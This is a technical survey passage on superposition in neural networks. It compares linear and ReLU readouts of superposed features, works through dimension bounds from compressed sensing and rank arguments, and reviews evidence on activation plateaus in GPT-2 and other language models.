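When features are unequal, a linear network does better by dropping the weakest ones than by superposing them all. If errors on feature i have importance Iᵢ and the feature has variance sᵢ, the best linear network with d dimensions keeps the d features with the largest products Iᵢsᵢ. For example, with two dimensions and three equally important features of variance 3, 2 and 1, dropping the weakest feature gives a loss of 1. Placing the three vectors 120 degrees apart gives a loss of about 1.64, even with the best linear reader. Sparsity can affect this ranking only through variance. A rarer feature usually has a lower variance, so a linear network is more likely to drop it.

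### Principal components

This is a case of an older result about principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied linear networks that compress their input into a narrow layer of width d and then reconstruct it. They proved that the best such network projects the data onto the first d principal components, so its error is the sum of the variances along the remaining components.

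If features are uncorrelated but have different variances, the principal components are the features themselves, so PCA keeps the d features with the highest variance. If the variances are equal, every direction has the same variance and PCA does equally well with any d-dimensional subspace, which explains the tie between overlapping features and dropping some of them.

Better training would not help, because Baldi and Hornik also showed that the error has no local minima apart from the global one. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) gives a new proof for networks of any depth, assuming only that no input variable is a linear combination of the others. More linear layers would not help either, because the layers multiply into a single matrix whose rank is limited by the narrowest layer. A long linear path through a transformer therefore has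 the same limit as a single matrix of that rank.

Representation vectors in a linear network may overlap even when the overlap serves no purpose, because an invertible change of coordinates leaves the output unchanged. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) point out in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that training therefore determines which subspace the network keeps but not the individual directions within it. A penalty on large weights removes much of this freedom, and the decoder then learns the principal directions.

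### Feature benefit and interference

The error formula also shows how the gain and the cost of an extra feature balance. Separating the diagonal entries of P from the rest gives

‖I − P‖² = the sum of (1 − bᵢ · aᵢ)² + the sum, over all i ≠ j, of (bᵢ · aⱼ)²

An expression of this form appears in Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, which analyses how linear networks learn. There, the first sum makes the incoming and outgoing weights for the same pattern grow and align, while the second pushes the weights for different patterns apart until they are orthogonal. The network learns strong patterns faster than weak ones and ends up with only the d strongest.

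Elhage and colleagues adapted this expression to a network that uses each representation vector as its own readout, and weighted the terms by importance. They call the first sum "feature benefit" and the second "interference". For features of equal importance, the loss is proportional to

the sum of (1 − |aᵢ|²)² + the sum, over all i ≠ j, of (aᵢ · aⱼ)²

Suppose that d features have orthogonal unit vectors and the network ignores one more feature, for a loss of 1. If the network instead gives that feature a vector of length t in any direction, the feature's own term falls from 1 to (1 − t²)² = 1 − 2t² + t⁴. Its squared overlaps with the other vectors add up to t², and the loss counts each pair twice, so interference rises by 2t². The total loss is then 1 + t⁴, which is t⁴ higher than if the network ignored the feature. To get back to 1, the network has to adjust the other vectors and lose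 accuracy on their features.

### Three vectors in a plane

In a plane, the simplest symmetrical case of more features than dimensions is three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active at strength 1 and each vector serves as its own readout, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The first reading is correct, but the other two, which should be 0, give a total squared error of 1/2.

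A linear reader can reduce this error by multiplying every reading by a constant c. The squared error becomes (1 − c)² + c²/2, which is smallest at c = 2/3. The readings are then 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, with a squared error of 1/3. Dropping one feature instead gives a squared error of 1 when that feature is active and 0 otherwise, which also averages 1/3. A ReLU applied to the original readings gives 1, 0 and 0, with no error.

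This comparison assumes a reader without a bias. If exactly one feature is always active at strength 1, a linear reader with a bias can add 1/3 to each rescaled reading and also get 1, 0 and 0. This works because the three strengths always add up to 1, so the features are correlated and vary in only two dimensions.

For a fairer test, let each feature be active at strength 1 independently with probability p, and give the linear reader its best bias. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the linear reader's expected total squared error is at least p(1 − p). The ReLU reader, with no bias, makes no error unless at least two features are active. When two are active, the readings before the ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU corrects the reading of the absent feature but leaves the active ones at half their true strength, for a squared error of 1/2. When all three are active, every reading is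 0 and the squared error is 3. The ReLU reader's expected total is therefore 1.5p²(1 + p), which is below the linear minimum whenever p is less than 1/3 and about 65 times lower at p = 0.01.

The ReLU cannot correct the two halved readings, because a reading of 1/2 could also come from a single feature active at half strength. If strengths can only be 0 or 1, a step function could turn 1/2 into 1, but if they vary continuously, no function of one reading alone can distinguish the two cases.

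### How a ReLU and a bias filter crosstalk

In the linear loss, the overlap aᵢ · aⱼ is squared, so a negative overlap costs as much as a positive one. Elhage and colleagues show how a ReLU changes this when only one feature is active. With strength 1, equal importance and a bias βⱼ for each reading, the interference sum becomes

the sum, over all i ≠ j, of ReLU(aⱼ · aᵢ + βⱼ)²

If the bias is zero, the ReLU turns any negative overlap into 0, which is the correct reading for an absent feature. In the example of an added vector of length t, the network can point the new vector away from all the others. The interference then adds no error, and the feature's own term falls to (1 − t²)², which reaches 0 at t = 1. This works only if strengths are never negative and the feature being read is absent.

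Negative overlaps alone do not allow much superposition. In d dimensions, at most 2d nonzero vectors can have pairwise dot products that are all zero or negative, as with d pairs of opposite vectors. With more than 2d vectors, some overlaps are positive, and the network needs a negative bias large enough to push the resulting crosstalk below zero. The bias causes no error on an input with no active features.

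Lengthening the vectors can partly offset what the bias subtracts from the readings of active features. Lengthening each of the five evenly spaced vectors from the earlier example to about 1.20 and setting every bias to −0.45 makes the readings exactly 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 when one feature is active at full strength. However, a feature at half strength gives a reading of only 0.28, and one below a strength of about 0.31 gives a reading of 0.

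Networks with many features use the same method. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) analyses networks in which every feature is equally common and strengths vary between 0 and 1. In a trained network with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the diagonal entries of P were about 1.29 and the biases about −0.18. When these networks are large, the crosstalk in each reading behaves like normally distributed noise. If the signal is scaled to equal the feature's strength, this noise has a variance of at least s(m/d − 1).

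This formula helps explain why a linear reader does so badly even when crosstalk looks small. Suppose there are 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, each active on one input in a thousand with a strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. About ten features are active at once, and s is about 0.00033. With the best arrangement, the noise has a variance of about 0.003, so its typical size is 0.055. That is small compared with an active feature, but the noise is present on every input and the feature is rarely active, so the noise has nine times the variance of the feature. The best linear reader shrinks every reading to a tenth and explains 10% of the variance. A ReLU with a bias of −0.2 almost always outputs zero when the feature is absent, and it explains about 89% of the variance if the noise is normally distributed with mean zero.

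Cowsik and colleagues show that when p is much smaller than d/m, and d/m is small, the ReLU reader's error per feature is of order p²m/d, up to logarithmic factors, while a linear reader's is of order p. They also show that no other function applied to each reading separately can do much better, because crosstalk on active features remains. Most of the remaining error is therefore in estimating how strong a feature is, rather than whether it is present. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove upper and lower bounds on the error for activation functions that raise a reading to a power. These bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

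### What the argument assumes

The bound s(m − d) applies to squared error averaged over inputs, which includes every small false reading of an absent feature. When features are rare, those readings make up most of the linear reader's error. If each reading only has to be within a fixed tolerance of the true value, these small errors are acceptable, and a reader can handle many more than d features as long as few are active at once.

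The bound also requires the features to be uncorrelated. In general, the smallest possible error is the sum of the variances along all but the first d principal components. For correlated features, this error can be far below the bound, or even zero, as in the example where exactly one of the three features is active at any time.

Finally, the reader has to recover all m features. If later layers need only d of them, the network can store those without crosstalk. Dividing the features among many linear readers does not avoid the bound, because each readout vector has its own minimum error, and these errors still add up to at least s(m − d) if the readers together cover every feature.

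The bound applies to the readings before any nonlinear step, and Shi and colleagues caution that it does not directly limit a nonlinear reader's error or the loss on a later task. A transformer's neurons do not have to reconstruct features. If a neuron's activation function sets a false reading to zero, that reading adds to the linear error but does not affect the neuron's output.

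## How many superposed features a linear readout can recover

The bound on squared error does not determine how many features a linear reader can recover to within a fixed tolerance. Recovery within a fixed tolerance is often enough for a neuron or a probe, because it only has to detect whether a feature is present.

Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions d are needed to recover each of m features to within a tolerance ε on every input with at most k active features. Feature strengths lie between −1 and 1, and the designer may choose both the representation vectors and the readout vectors. For a fixed ε, and ignoring constant factors, linear readouts need at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and k² log m are enough. For nonlinear methods, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.

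In all three formulas, the number of features m appears only inside a logarithm, so m can grow exponentially with d. Linear readout needs more dimensions than nonlinear readout because its requirement grows faster with k, the number of active features. Doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear readout, but only about doubles those needed for nonlinear readout.

### The nonlinear benchmark

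The nonlinear figure comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers sparse vectors from fewer measurements than they have entries. Here the d entries of h are the measurements, and the m feature strengths are the unknowns. Since m exceeds d, infinitely many lists of strengths produce the same h, but usually only one is sparse. Two inputs with k active features each differ in at most 2k strengths, so they produce different activation vectors if every set of 2k representation vectors is linearly independent. Random vectors almost surely meet this condition when d is at least 2k.

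Basis pursuit is the standard way to avoid trying every possible set of k features, which would take far too long. It picks the list of strengths that reproduces h exactly and has the smallest sum of absolute values. A computer can solve this problem efficiently, and with suitable representation vectors the answer is exactly right when d is of order k log(m/k). The method is nonlinear because the set of features in the answer changes with h.

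The constants matter at realistic sizes. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) proves that 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4 + 1 random measurements are enough, with high probability, to recover one given list of strengths. For a million features (m) with 100 active (k), that is about 1,970 dimensions. Guaranteeing that the same vectors work for every list with k active features requires more measurements. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* shows that 11.7k(1.5 + ln(m/k)) are enough, or about 12,500 in this example.

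### Why k² log m dimensions are enough

The upper bound for linear readouts uses the coin-toss vectors described earlier. Each feature's representation vector is also its readout vector, and no two vectors overlap by more than ε/k. At most k active features add crosstalk to a reading, each at most ε/k, so the total is at most ε.

Keeping all overlaps below μ requires on the order of (log m)/μ² dimensions. Setting μ = ε/k makes this (k²/ε²) log m. With the constants included, d = 4k² ln(m)/ε² is enough. The factor k² comes from allowing for all k overlaps to push the reading in the same direction.

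The guarantee is useful only when k is small. With d = 4,096, ε = 0.5 and at most five active features, the permitted overlap is 0.1, which allows the 28,000 vectors calculated earlier. If six features can be active, the guarantee covers only about 1,200, fewer than the 4,096 features that could each have their own dimension.

### Why linear readouts need almost that many

Shi and colleagues note that the Welch bound makes the factor k² unavoidable only for proofs that limit each overlap separately, as the one above does. It leaves open whether a better arrangement of the vectors could avoid the factor. The lower bound by Garg and colleagues, however, covers every choice of representation and readout vectors.

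The proof starts from the table P with entries Pᵢⱼ = bᵢ · aⱼ, whose rank is at most d. If feature i alone is active at strength 1, its reading is Pᵢᵢ, which must be within ε of 1. If k other features are active instead, the reading for feature i is the sum of their entries in row i, which must be smaller than ε in size. If some row has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size, at least k of them have the same sign, and activating those k features produces crosstalk greater than ε. The proof therefore only has to show that such a row exists when d is too small.

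A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that large entries must exist. If an n-by-n table has ones on the diagonal and every other entry is smaller than η in size, its rank must be at least of order

log n / (η² log(1/η))

for η between 1/√n and 1/2. With η = ε/k, this becomes order (k²/log k) log n. If d is smaller than that, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k. (The diagonal entries of P are only close to 1, but rescaling the rows fixes this.) However, one large entry is not enough for a contradiction, which requires 2k of them in the same row.

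Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. Each group must contain an interfering pair, meaning that the reading of one feature picks up more than ε/k from the other. So in a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each pair that does not interfere, no r points are all joined to each other. Turán's theorem limits how many lines such a graph can have, which implies that at least 2km pairs interfere. Each interfering pair puts a large entry in one of the m rows, so some row has at least 2k large entries.

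For example, with 100,000 features and k = 10, each group has about 2,439 features. If every such group contains an interfering pair, there must be at least 2 million interfering pairs, or an average of 20 per feature. Some readout vector then picks up more than ε/10 from each of 20 features, and at least ten of these contributions have the same sign.

The theorem applies only when ε is greater than k^(3/2)·√5/√m, and its constant factor is unspecified. Shi and colleagues restate it for k of at most order log m, so only a small number of a million features can be active.

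### Adding a bias and an activation function

Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound for a linear reader also holds for a layer of neurons, each of which adds a bias to its reading and applies an activation function. Suppose that every feature is either 0 or 1, and that a neuron's output should be positive exactly when its feature is present, on every input with at most k active features. If the activation function never decreases, as with a ReLU, a larger output can come only from a larger reading. The neuron's reading must then be higher on every such input that contains the feature than on any that lacks it.

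A plain threshold on the linear reading could therefore also separate the two groups of inputs. Garg and colleagues use Alon's and Turán's theorems again to prove that such a threshold needs at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions.

This result is compatible with the filtering described earlier. A ReLU can discard crosstalk that falls below its threshold, but it cannot separate the readings of present and absent features when those readings overlap. Suppose crosstalk from one combination of features gives an absent feature a reading of 0.9, and crosstalk from another combination lowers the same feature's reading to 0.8 when it is present. Any threshold low enough to detect the feature when it is present also produces a false detection when it is absent.

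An activation function can still improve accuracy by a constant factor. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, a linear readout without a bias must be wrong by at least 0.5 on some input, even if only one feature is active at a time, while a readout with a ReLU makes no error. The corollary covers only neurons that each apply an activation function to a single linear reading. Garg and colleagues leave open what a two-layer network could recover by combining the outputs of many such neurons.

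### When representation and readout vectors differ

Representation vectors can overlap far more than those for "cat" and "happy" and still allow accurate linear reading. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme example from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and two further unit vectors p and q, which are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the rest. They set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq

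The product bᵢ · aⱼ is then close to cᵢ · cⱼ, because p and q contribute almost nothing to it. With λ = 3, the cosine similarity is about 0.9 between any two representation vectors and between any two readout vectors, but only about 0.1 between a feature's representation vector and its readout vector. The right readouts have almost no crosstalk, although someone who looked only at the representation vectors would expect it to be severe.

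The construction needs long vectors, each with a length of about 3.2 when λ = 3. If no representation or readout vector is longer than γ, the cosine similarity between a feature's representation and readout vectors must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². As ε approaches 0 with γ = 1, these two vectors must converge, and the vectors of different features must become orthogonal. This happens slowly, since at ε = 0.01 the bound still allows a cosine similarity of 0.15 between different features.

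The distinction matters for sparse autoencoders, which learn two vectors for each feature, one to detect it and one to rebuild the activation vector. Researchers have disagreed about which vector is the feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues point out that a feature can have a separate direction for each role.

### When the active features are fixed in advance

The quadratic scaling comes from requiring accurate readings on every possible input. The designer has to choose the vectors first, and they must then work for whichever k active features cause the most crosstalk. Vompa instead fixes the set of active features, draws the feature directions at random, and calculates how likely the readings are to fail. Each vector again serves as its own readout.

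Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, with either sign equally likely. If k features are active at full strength, the crosstalk in a reading is the sum of about k such overlaps. Since they partly cancel, the total has a typical size of √(k/d), compared with k/√d if they all had the same sign. Vompa proves that the crosstalk in a given reading reaches ε with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/(2k)). Summing this over all m readings shows that the chance of any failure is at most δ if

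d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

This bound is proportional to k. With a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 3,060 dimensions for k = 20 and 15,300 for k = 100. Lowering the tolerance to 0.1 multiplies these numbers by 25. If the activation vector also contains noise, part of the tolerance has to cover it. Reserving half the tolerance for noise quadruples the dimensions needed to control crosstalk.

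Vompa also ran simulations with up to 24 active features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. A calculation that treats crosstalk as normally distributed closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, had already found the same contrast for sets of symbols. They represent a set as the sum of its symbols' random vectors and use a threshold at half the expected signal to test whether a symbol belongs to the set. With this method, decoding every set of up to k symbols correctly takes on the order of k² log m dimensions, while decoding any one fixed set with high probability takes on the order of k log m. Vompa's version also covers features of varying strength and separates crosstalk from noise.

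The two kinds of guarantee differ because there are so many possible inputs. There are about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to choose ten active features from 100,000. If the readings failed on only one in a billion of these combinations, more than 10³⁴ combinations would still fail. A guarantee for every input rules out all of these failures, even though a random input would almost never cause one.

Neither guarantee exactly describes the inputs that matter for a language model, which are those that occur in real text. Training fits the feature directions to the text, so they depend on which features occur together. It could separate the directions of features that often appear together, or align them, as with "December" and "Christmas". Vompa calls the connection between this theory and language models speculative because the proof assumes directions spread uniformly in space.

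### How much nonlinear recovery gains on typical inputs

For a fixed active set, the advantage of nonlinear recovery can shrink to a constant factor. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008) studied a method that takes the dot product of h with every representation vector and selects the k features with the largest values. The selection is nonlinear, but its only inputs are these linear readings. When noise is negligible and all active features are equally strong, about 8k ln(m − k) dimensions are enough for this method. The lasso, a standard sparse coding method, needs about 2k ln(m − k).

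The gap widens when strengths differ, because crosstalk from strong features can hide a weak one. If the weakest active feature's squared strength is one tenth of the average, the sufficient number for the simple method rises tenfold, to about 40 times the lasso's requirement. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the lasso's main benefit at low noise is detecting weak features.

They also prove that, at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, every method needs at least order k log(m − k) dimensions, so a better algorithm could improve on the linear readings by only a constant factor. The worst-case gap of a factor of k between linear and nonlinear recovery therefore does not apply to typical inputs with features of similar strength.

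### Dimensions for a million features

The following table applies the explicit sufficient conditions to a million features. The linear rows use a tolerance of 0.5, and the linear figures for a fixed active set allow a 1% chance of failure. Sparse optimisation recovers the strengths exactly.

| Method | Inputs covered | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | One given input, with high probability | 460 | 1,970 |
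| Sparse optimisation | Every input | 2,900 | 12,500 |
| Linear readout | One fixed active set | 3,060 | 15,300 |
| Linear readout | Every input | 88,000 | 2.2 million |

These figures are upper limits on the number of dimensions each method needs, and better proofs or better vectors could lower them. The last figure is more than the million dimensions that would give each feature its own, so superposing the features with this construction would be pointless.

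*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives much lower figures for a million features (m) with 100 active (k), about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. The paper points out that a typical transformer width of 4,096 lies between the two. However, these figures are k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) without their constant factors. Including the constant raises the nonlinear figure to 1,970 for a given input, which is still below 4,096.

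The linear figure of 20,000 is not a proven minimum. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, and it applies at these values only if the tolerance is above 2.2, more than twice the strength of a fully active feature. It is also a worst-case result. With random vectors in 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features of strength 1, crosstalk is typically about 0.16. If the crosstalk is normally distributed, a threshold of 0.7 would miss about three of the 100 active features and wrongly detect about four of the million others. Linear readout at this width would be imperfect, but most of the information would be accessible.

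### Small single errors and a large total error

An example with fewer features shows how individual readings can be accurate even when the total error is large. Suppose a network represents 100,000 features with random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and each vector serves as its own readout. Ten features are active at strength 1. The crosstalk in each reading is typically about √(10/1,000) = 0.1, so each feature is easy to read on its own. Active features read about 1 and absent ones about 0, usually to within 0.2.

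The squared crosstalk averages about 0.01 per reading, or about 1,000 in total over 100,000 readings. The squared strengths of the ten active features add up to only 10. This reader's total squared error is therefore about 100 times that of a reader that outputs zero for every feature.

The best linear reader multiplies all the readings by about 0.01. This lowers the total squared error to about 9.9, as the rank argument predicts. But it also shrinks the reading for an active feature to about 0.01 and typical crosstalk to about 0.001, so active features are exactly as hard to detect as before.

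A threshold of 0.5 on the original readings removes nearly all the crosstalk. An absent feature passes only if its crosstalk reaches five times the typical size, which happens about three times in ten million if crosstalk is normally distributed. With 99,990 absent features, that is about 0.03 false detections per input. Keeping readings above the threshold unchanged and setting the rest to zero reduces the total squared error from about 1,000 to about 0.1. Most of the remaining error is crosstalk on the ten active features.

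The best threshold is somewhat higher than 0.5 because absent features outnumber active ones by about 10,000 to 1, which makes false detections the main risk. A threshold of 0.6 balances false detections against missed features and reduces the share of inputs with any mistake from about 3% to about 0.02%. Vompa's proven bound is more conservative. With 1,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.5, it guarantees only that the failure rate is below 75%, and it requires about 1,345 dimensions to guarantee a rate below 1%.

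For some inputs, there is still no threshold that separates the active features from the absent ones. For any given feature, the ten others that overlap its readout vector most have an average overlap of about 0.125. If exactly those ten are active, the absent feature reads about 1.25, higher than a typical active one. Sparse optimisation can still reject it, because the ten active features already rebuild h exactly. Including the absent feature would add a component that further features would have to cancel, increasing the sum of the strengths. A single linear readout measures only one direction of h, so it cannot show whether other features already account for the reading.

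## Whether nonlinear layers keep crosstalk from accumulating

Even small errors in reading superposed features matter in a deep network, because each layer computes with its readings and writes the results back, passing its errors to the next layer. If every layer enlarges these errors, they eventually exceed the signal.

### Which readable features a network can keep computing with

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) compares three definitions of a readable feature, for features that are either present (1) or absent (0). A feature is linearly separable if some readout vector gives a higher reading on every input that has the feature than on any input that lacks it, however small the margin. It is linearly readable with error ε if the reading is within ε of the feature's value on every input, which is linear accessibility applied to binary features.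 It is readable through a ReLU layer if its reading after a ReLU has a small average error over inputs.

Linear readability carries over from layer to layer. If the reading of each of two features is within ε of its true value of 0 or 1, their sum is within 2ε of 0, 1 or 2. A neuron like the earlier one for "Eiffel Tower", with a bias of −1, then outputs the logical AND of the features to within 2ε, and the next layer can use this output in the same way. However, the possible error doubles with each layer, so an initial error of 0.01 could grow past 1 after seven layers.

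Linear separability does not guarantee that a nonlinear layer can restore readings to nearly 0 or 1, because the gap between readings with and without the feature can be arbitrarily small. In an example from Hänni and colleagues, the activation vector is a point (x, y) in a square, one feature is present when x > 0, and the other when y > 0. The readings at x = 0.001 and x = −0.001 differ by only 0.002, and other pairs of points are even closer. A layer with fixed weights can magnify differences only by a limited factor, so it cannot output nearly 1 whenever the feature is present and nearly 0 whenever it is absent.

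An MLP layer can make the AND and the OR of these features linearly separable, although Hänni and colleagues state that none can. ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) is positive exactly when at least one feature is present, and six ReLU neurons can produce an output that is positive exactly when both are. But for inputs near the boundary, these outputs are so close to zero that even slight crosstalk reverses the answer.

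A small average error after a ReLU does not guarantee that the layer is accurate on any particular input. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) describes layers whose expected share of wrong outputs is below 10⁻²¹ but which still fail on most inputs. This can happen when a layer has so many outputs that at least one is usually wrong.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

To show that a layer can compute in superposition, Hänni and colleagues consider computing the AND of every pair of m features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution uses one neuron per pair.

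Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs 0 unless at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both of two features reads their AND.

For example, suppose each of 10,000 neurons connects to any given feature with probability 0.1, so about 100 neurons connect to both feature A and feature B. The reading for "A and B" is the average output of those 100 neurons. If only A and B are active, all 100 output 1 and the reading is 1. If only A and C are active, about 10 of the 100 also connect to C and output 1, so the reading is 0.1 when it should be 0. If only C and D are active, about one of the 100 connects to both, so the reading is 0.01.

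Quadrupling the number of neurons and halving the connection probability leaves 100 shared neurons for each pair and halves the larger error to 0.05. In general, the error is of order k²/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of neurons. For fixed k and ε, d only needs to grow as a power of log m.

This assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, every neuron also adds up their crosstalk. A neuron in the example adds about 100 readings, so random errors of 0.05 in each would shift its total by about 0.5. For this case, Hänni and colleagues give a count of order m^(2/3) neurons in their abstract and order √m in one of their theorems, again up to logarithmic factors. Both are far fewer than one neuron per pair.

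Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, even if its weights are random and it has no biases. The readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the others. The total averages zero unless both features are present. An AND can therefore be readable from a layer even if training did not produce it and no later layer uses it.

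### Rounding between layers

Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each AND layer to stop the error from growing. It assigns every feature a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign for each. Each neuron sums the signed readings of its features, and a staircase function built from ReLUs rounds the total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. If the total is off by less than 1/3, rounding removes the error completely. This corrects present features as well as absent ones, which a single ReLU with a bias cannot do, but it works only because feature strengths are always 0 or 1.

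The rounded output contains new crosstalk, because features share neurons. Its size is of order √(k/d), however many layers came before. Each neuron in the next error-correction layer collects about m/√(kd) readings. If each reading has a random error of √(k/d), the neuron's total is off by about

√m · k^(1/4) / d^(3/4)

This stays below 1/3 as long as m is well below d^(3/2). Hänni and colleagues conclude that a network of width d can carry out a logical circuit with about d^(3/2) features per layer, and that the depth can be any fixed power of m. The guarantee holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that activate few features at every stage.

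The theorem describes very wide networks, and the formula gives smaller errors as width grows. With 10,000 neurons and 20,000 features, four of them active, the typical error in a neuron's total is 0.2. If errors are normally distributed, about one neuron in ten is off by more than 1/3. With a million neurons and two million features, the typical error is 0.06, and such failures almost never happen.

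Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing m output features takes at least order √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters, for tasks that include pairwise logical operations. The number of features can therefore grow at most about quadratically with the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that compute pairwise ANDs with order √m · log m neurons. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), these networks surpass the d^(3/2) features of Hänni and colleagues by applying a threshold after every stage. Storing m features can take as few as order log m dimensions, exponentially fewer than the number of neurons needed to compute with them.

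### Circuits that share neurons

*Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) tracks the error layer by layer. It corrects an earlier post that miscalculated how errors spread through several layers. In the earlier post's construction, errors grow too fast for the network to work.

The corrected version fits T small circuits, each w neurons wide, into a network with d neurons per layer, where Tw is greater than d. Only k circuits are active on any input. The network represents each circuit neuron with several network neurons, and any two neurons from different circuits share at most one network neuron.

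Most of the error passes through inactive circuits. In one layer, active circuits leak signal into inactive ones through shared neurons. In the next, the inactive circuits' weights, which are present on every input, carry that signal back into the active circuits. Without filtering, this would multiply the error by about √(Tw/d) per layer.

The flat part of the ReLU breaks most of these connections. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits receives an input at or below zero and ignores small errors, so whatever leaked into it disappears. A neuron that serves an active circuit has to pass the signal and passes the noise with it. The error in inactive circuits therefore stays at about √(kw/d), while the error in active circuits at layer l grows to about

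√((l − 1)kT) · w/d

Suppose the network has 10,000 neurons per layer and contains 5,000 circuits of ten neurons each, and two circuits are active. Without filtering, the error would grow by a factor of 2.2 per layer, or about 1,400 over nine layers. With filtering, and ignoring constant factors, the error in active circuits is about 0.1 at layer 2 and 0.3 at layer 10, so it still accumulates, but only with the square root of depth. To keep every circuit accurate on every input, T can be at most of order d²/(k²w²), up to logarithmic factors. This limit is quadratic in the width, like the one Adler and Shavit found.

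The calculation assumes that inactive circuits tolerate small errors and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. It also implies that very few neurons are active at once, but about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active on a typical input. Linsefors and Bushnaq reply that neurons can filter out crosstalk while active if they work in pairs. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0 and also above 1, where both neurons are active.

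### What the residual stream keeps

The networks in both constructions have no residual stream, so each layer replaces the vector it reads. In a transformer, the crosstalk that a neuron filters out of its own output stays in the stream, so every later layer that reads the same feature must filter it again. *Circuits in Superposition 2* notes that its results can extend to residual networks, but only if the circuits are embedded differently, because otherwise the errors spread.

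Crosstalk in the residual stream grows when layers add features without cancelling old ones, because the number of active features, k, then includes those left by all earlier layers. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, ten active features of strength 1 cause typical crosstalk of 0.05. If each of 50 layers adds ten more and cancels none, the crosstalk reaches 0.35. Erasing features that are no longer needed therefore helps keep crosstalk bounded.

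Crosstalk that passes a neuron's threshold causes a separate problem, a false output. The neuron writes a feature that is not present, and the residual stream carries it forward like any other. If each of 50 layers adds an independent error of 0.02 to a reading, the total error is typically about 0.14. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is 1. Filtering therefore has to keep most false outputs from entering the stream.

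### Small changes to the activations of language models

If trained models filter crosstalk, small errors in their activation vectors should have little effect on their output. A random change to a vector alters many readings slightly, and thresholds should remove most of these changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report: Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT-2*, tested this on the smallest GPT-2. They ran the model on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's vector near the start of the model in random directions, keeping its length fixed. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed immediately.

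The flat region around a real vector is called an activation plateau. Heimersheim warned that it might have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on vectors unlike those it normally produces.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one real vector to another instead. For each of 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, they replaced the last token's vector after the first layer with 50 different mixtures of the two prompts' vectors, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As the mixture shifted toward the second prompt, the output of trained models typically stayed close to that of the first prompt and then jumped to that of the second, while the output of untrained models changed at an almost even rate. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. They saw similar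 results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

These results also suggest an explanation that does not involve crosstalk. In the smallest model, the output changed abruptly between prompts that called for different next words, but evenly between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". A network that sorts contexts by what comes next would respond this way even if each feature had its own dimension.

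MLP layers produce the plateaus, as the theory predicts. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the mixing experiment in GPT-2 Large and found that the plateaus grow flatter with each layer. Holding the MLP outputs constant across all mixtures eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also appeared in the version of the model from which Baroni and colleagues had removed LayerNorm. These results place the nonlinearity in the MLPs, but it would probably also be there if the plateaus came from sorting contexts.

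In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built artificial activation vectors from features found by a sparse autoencoder. These vectors did not have plateaus like those around real vectors. This result fits the filtering account poorly. If plateaus arise because a few features are active and thresholds hold the rest at zero, the artificial vectors should have similar plateaus. However, the autoencoder's features may differ from those the model uses.

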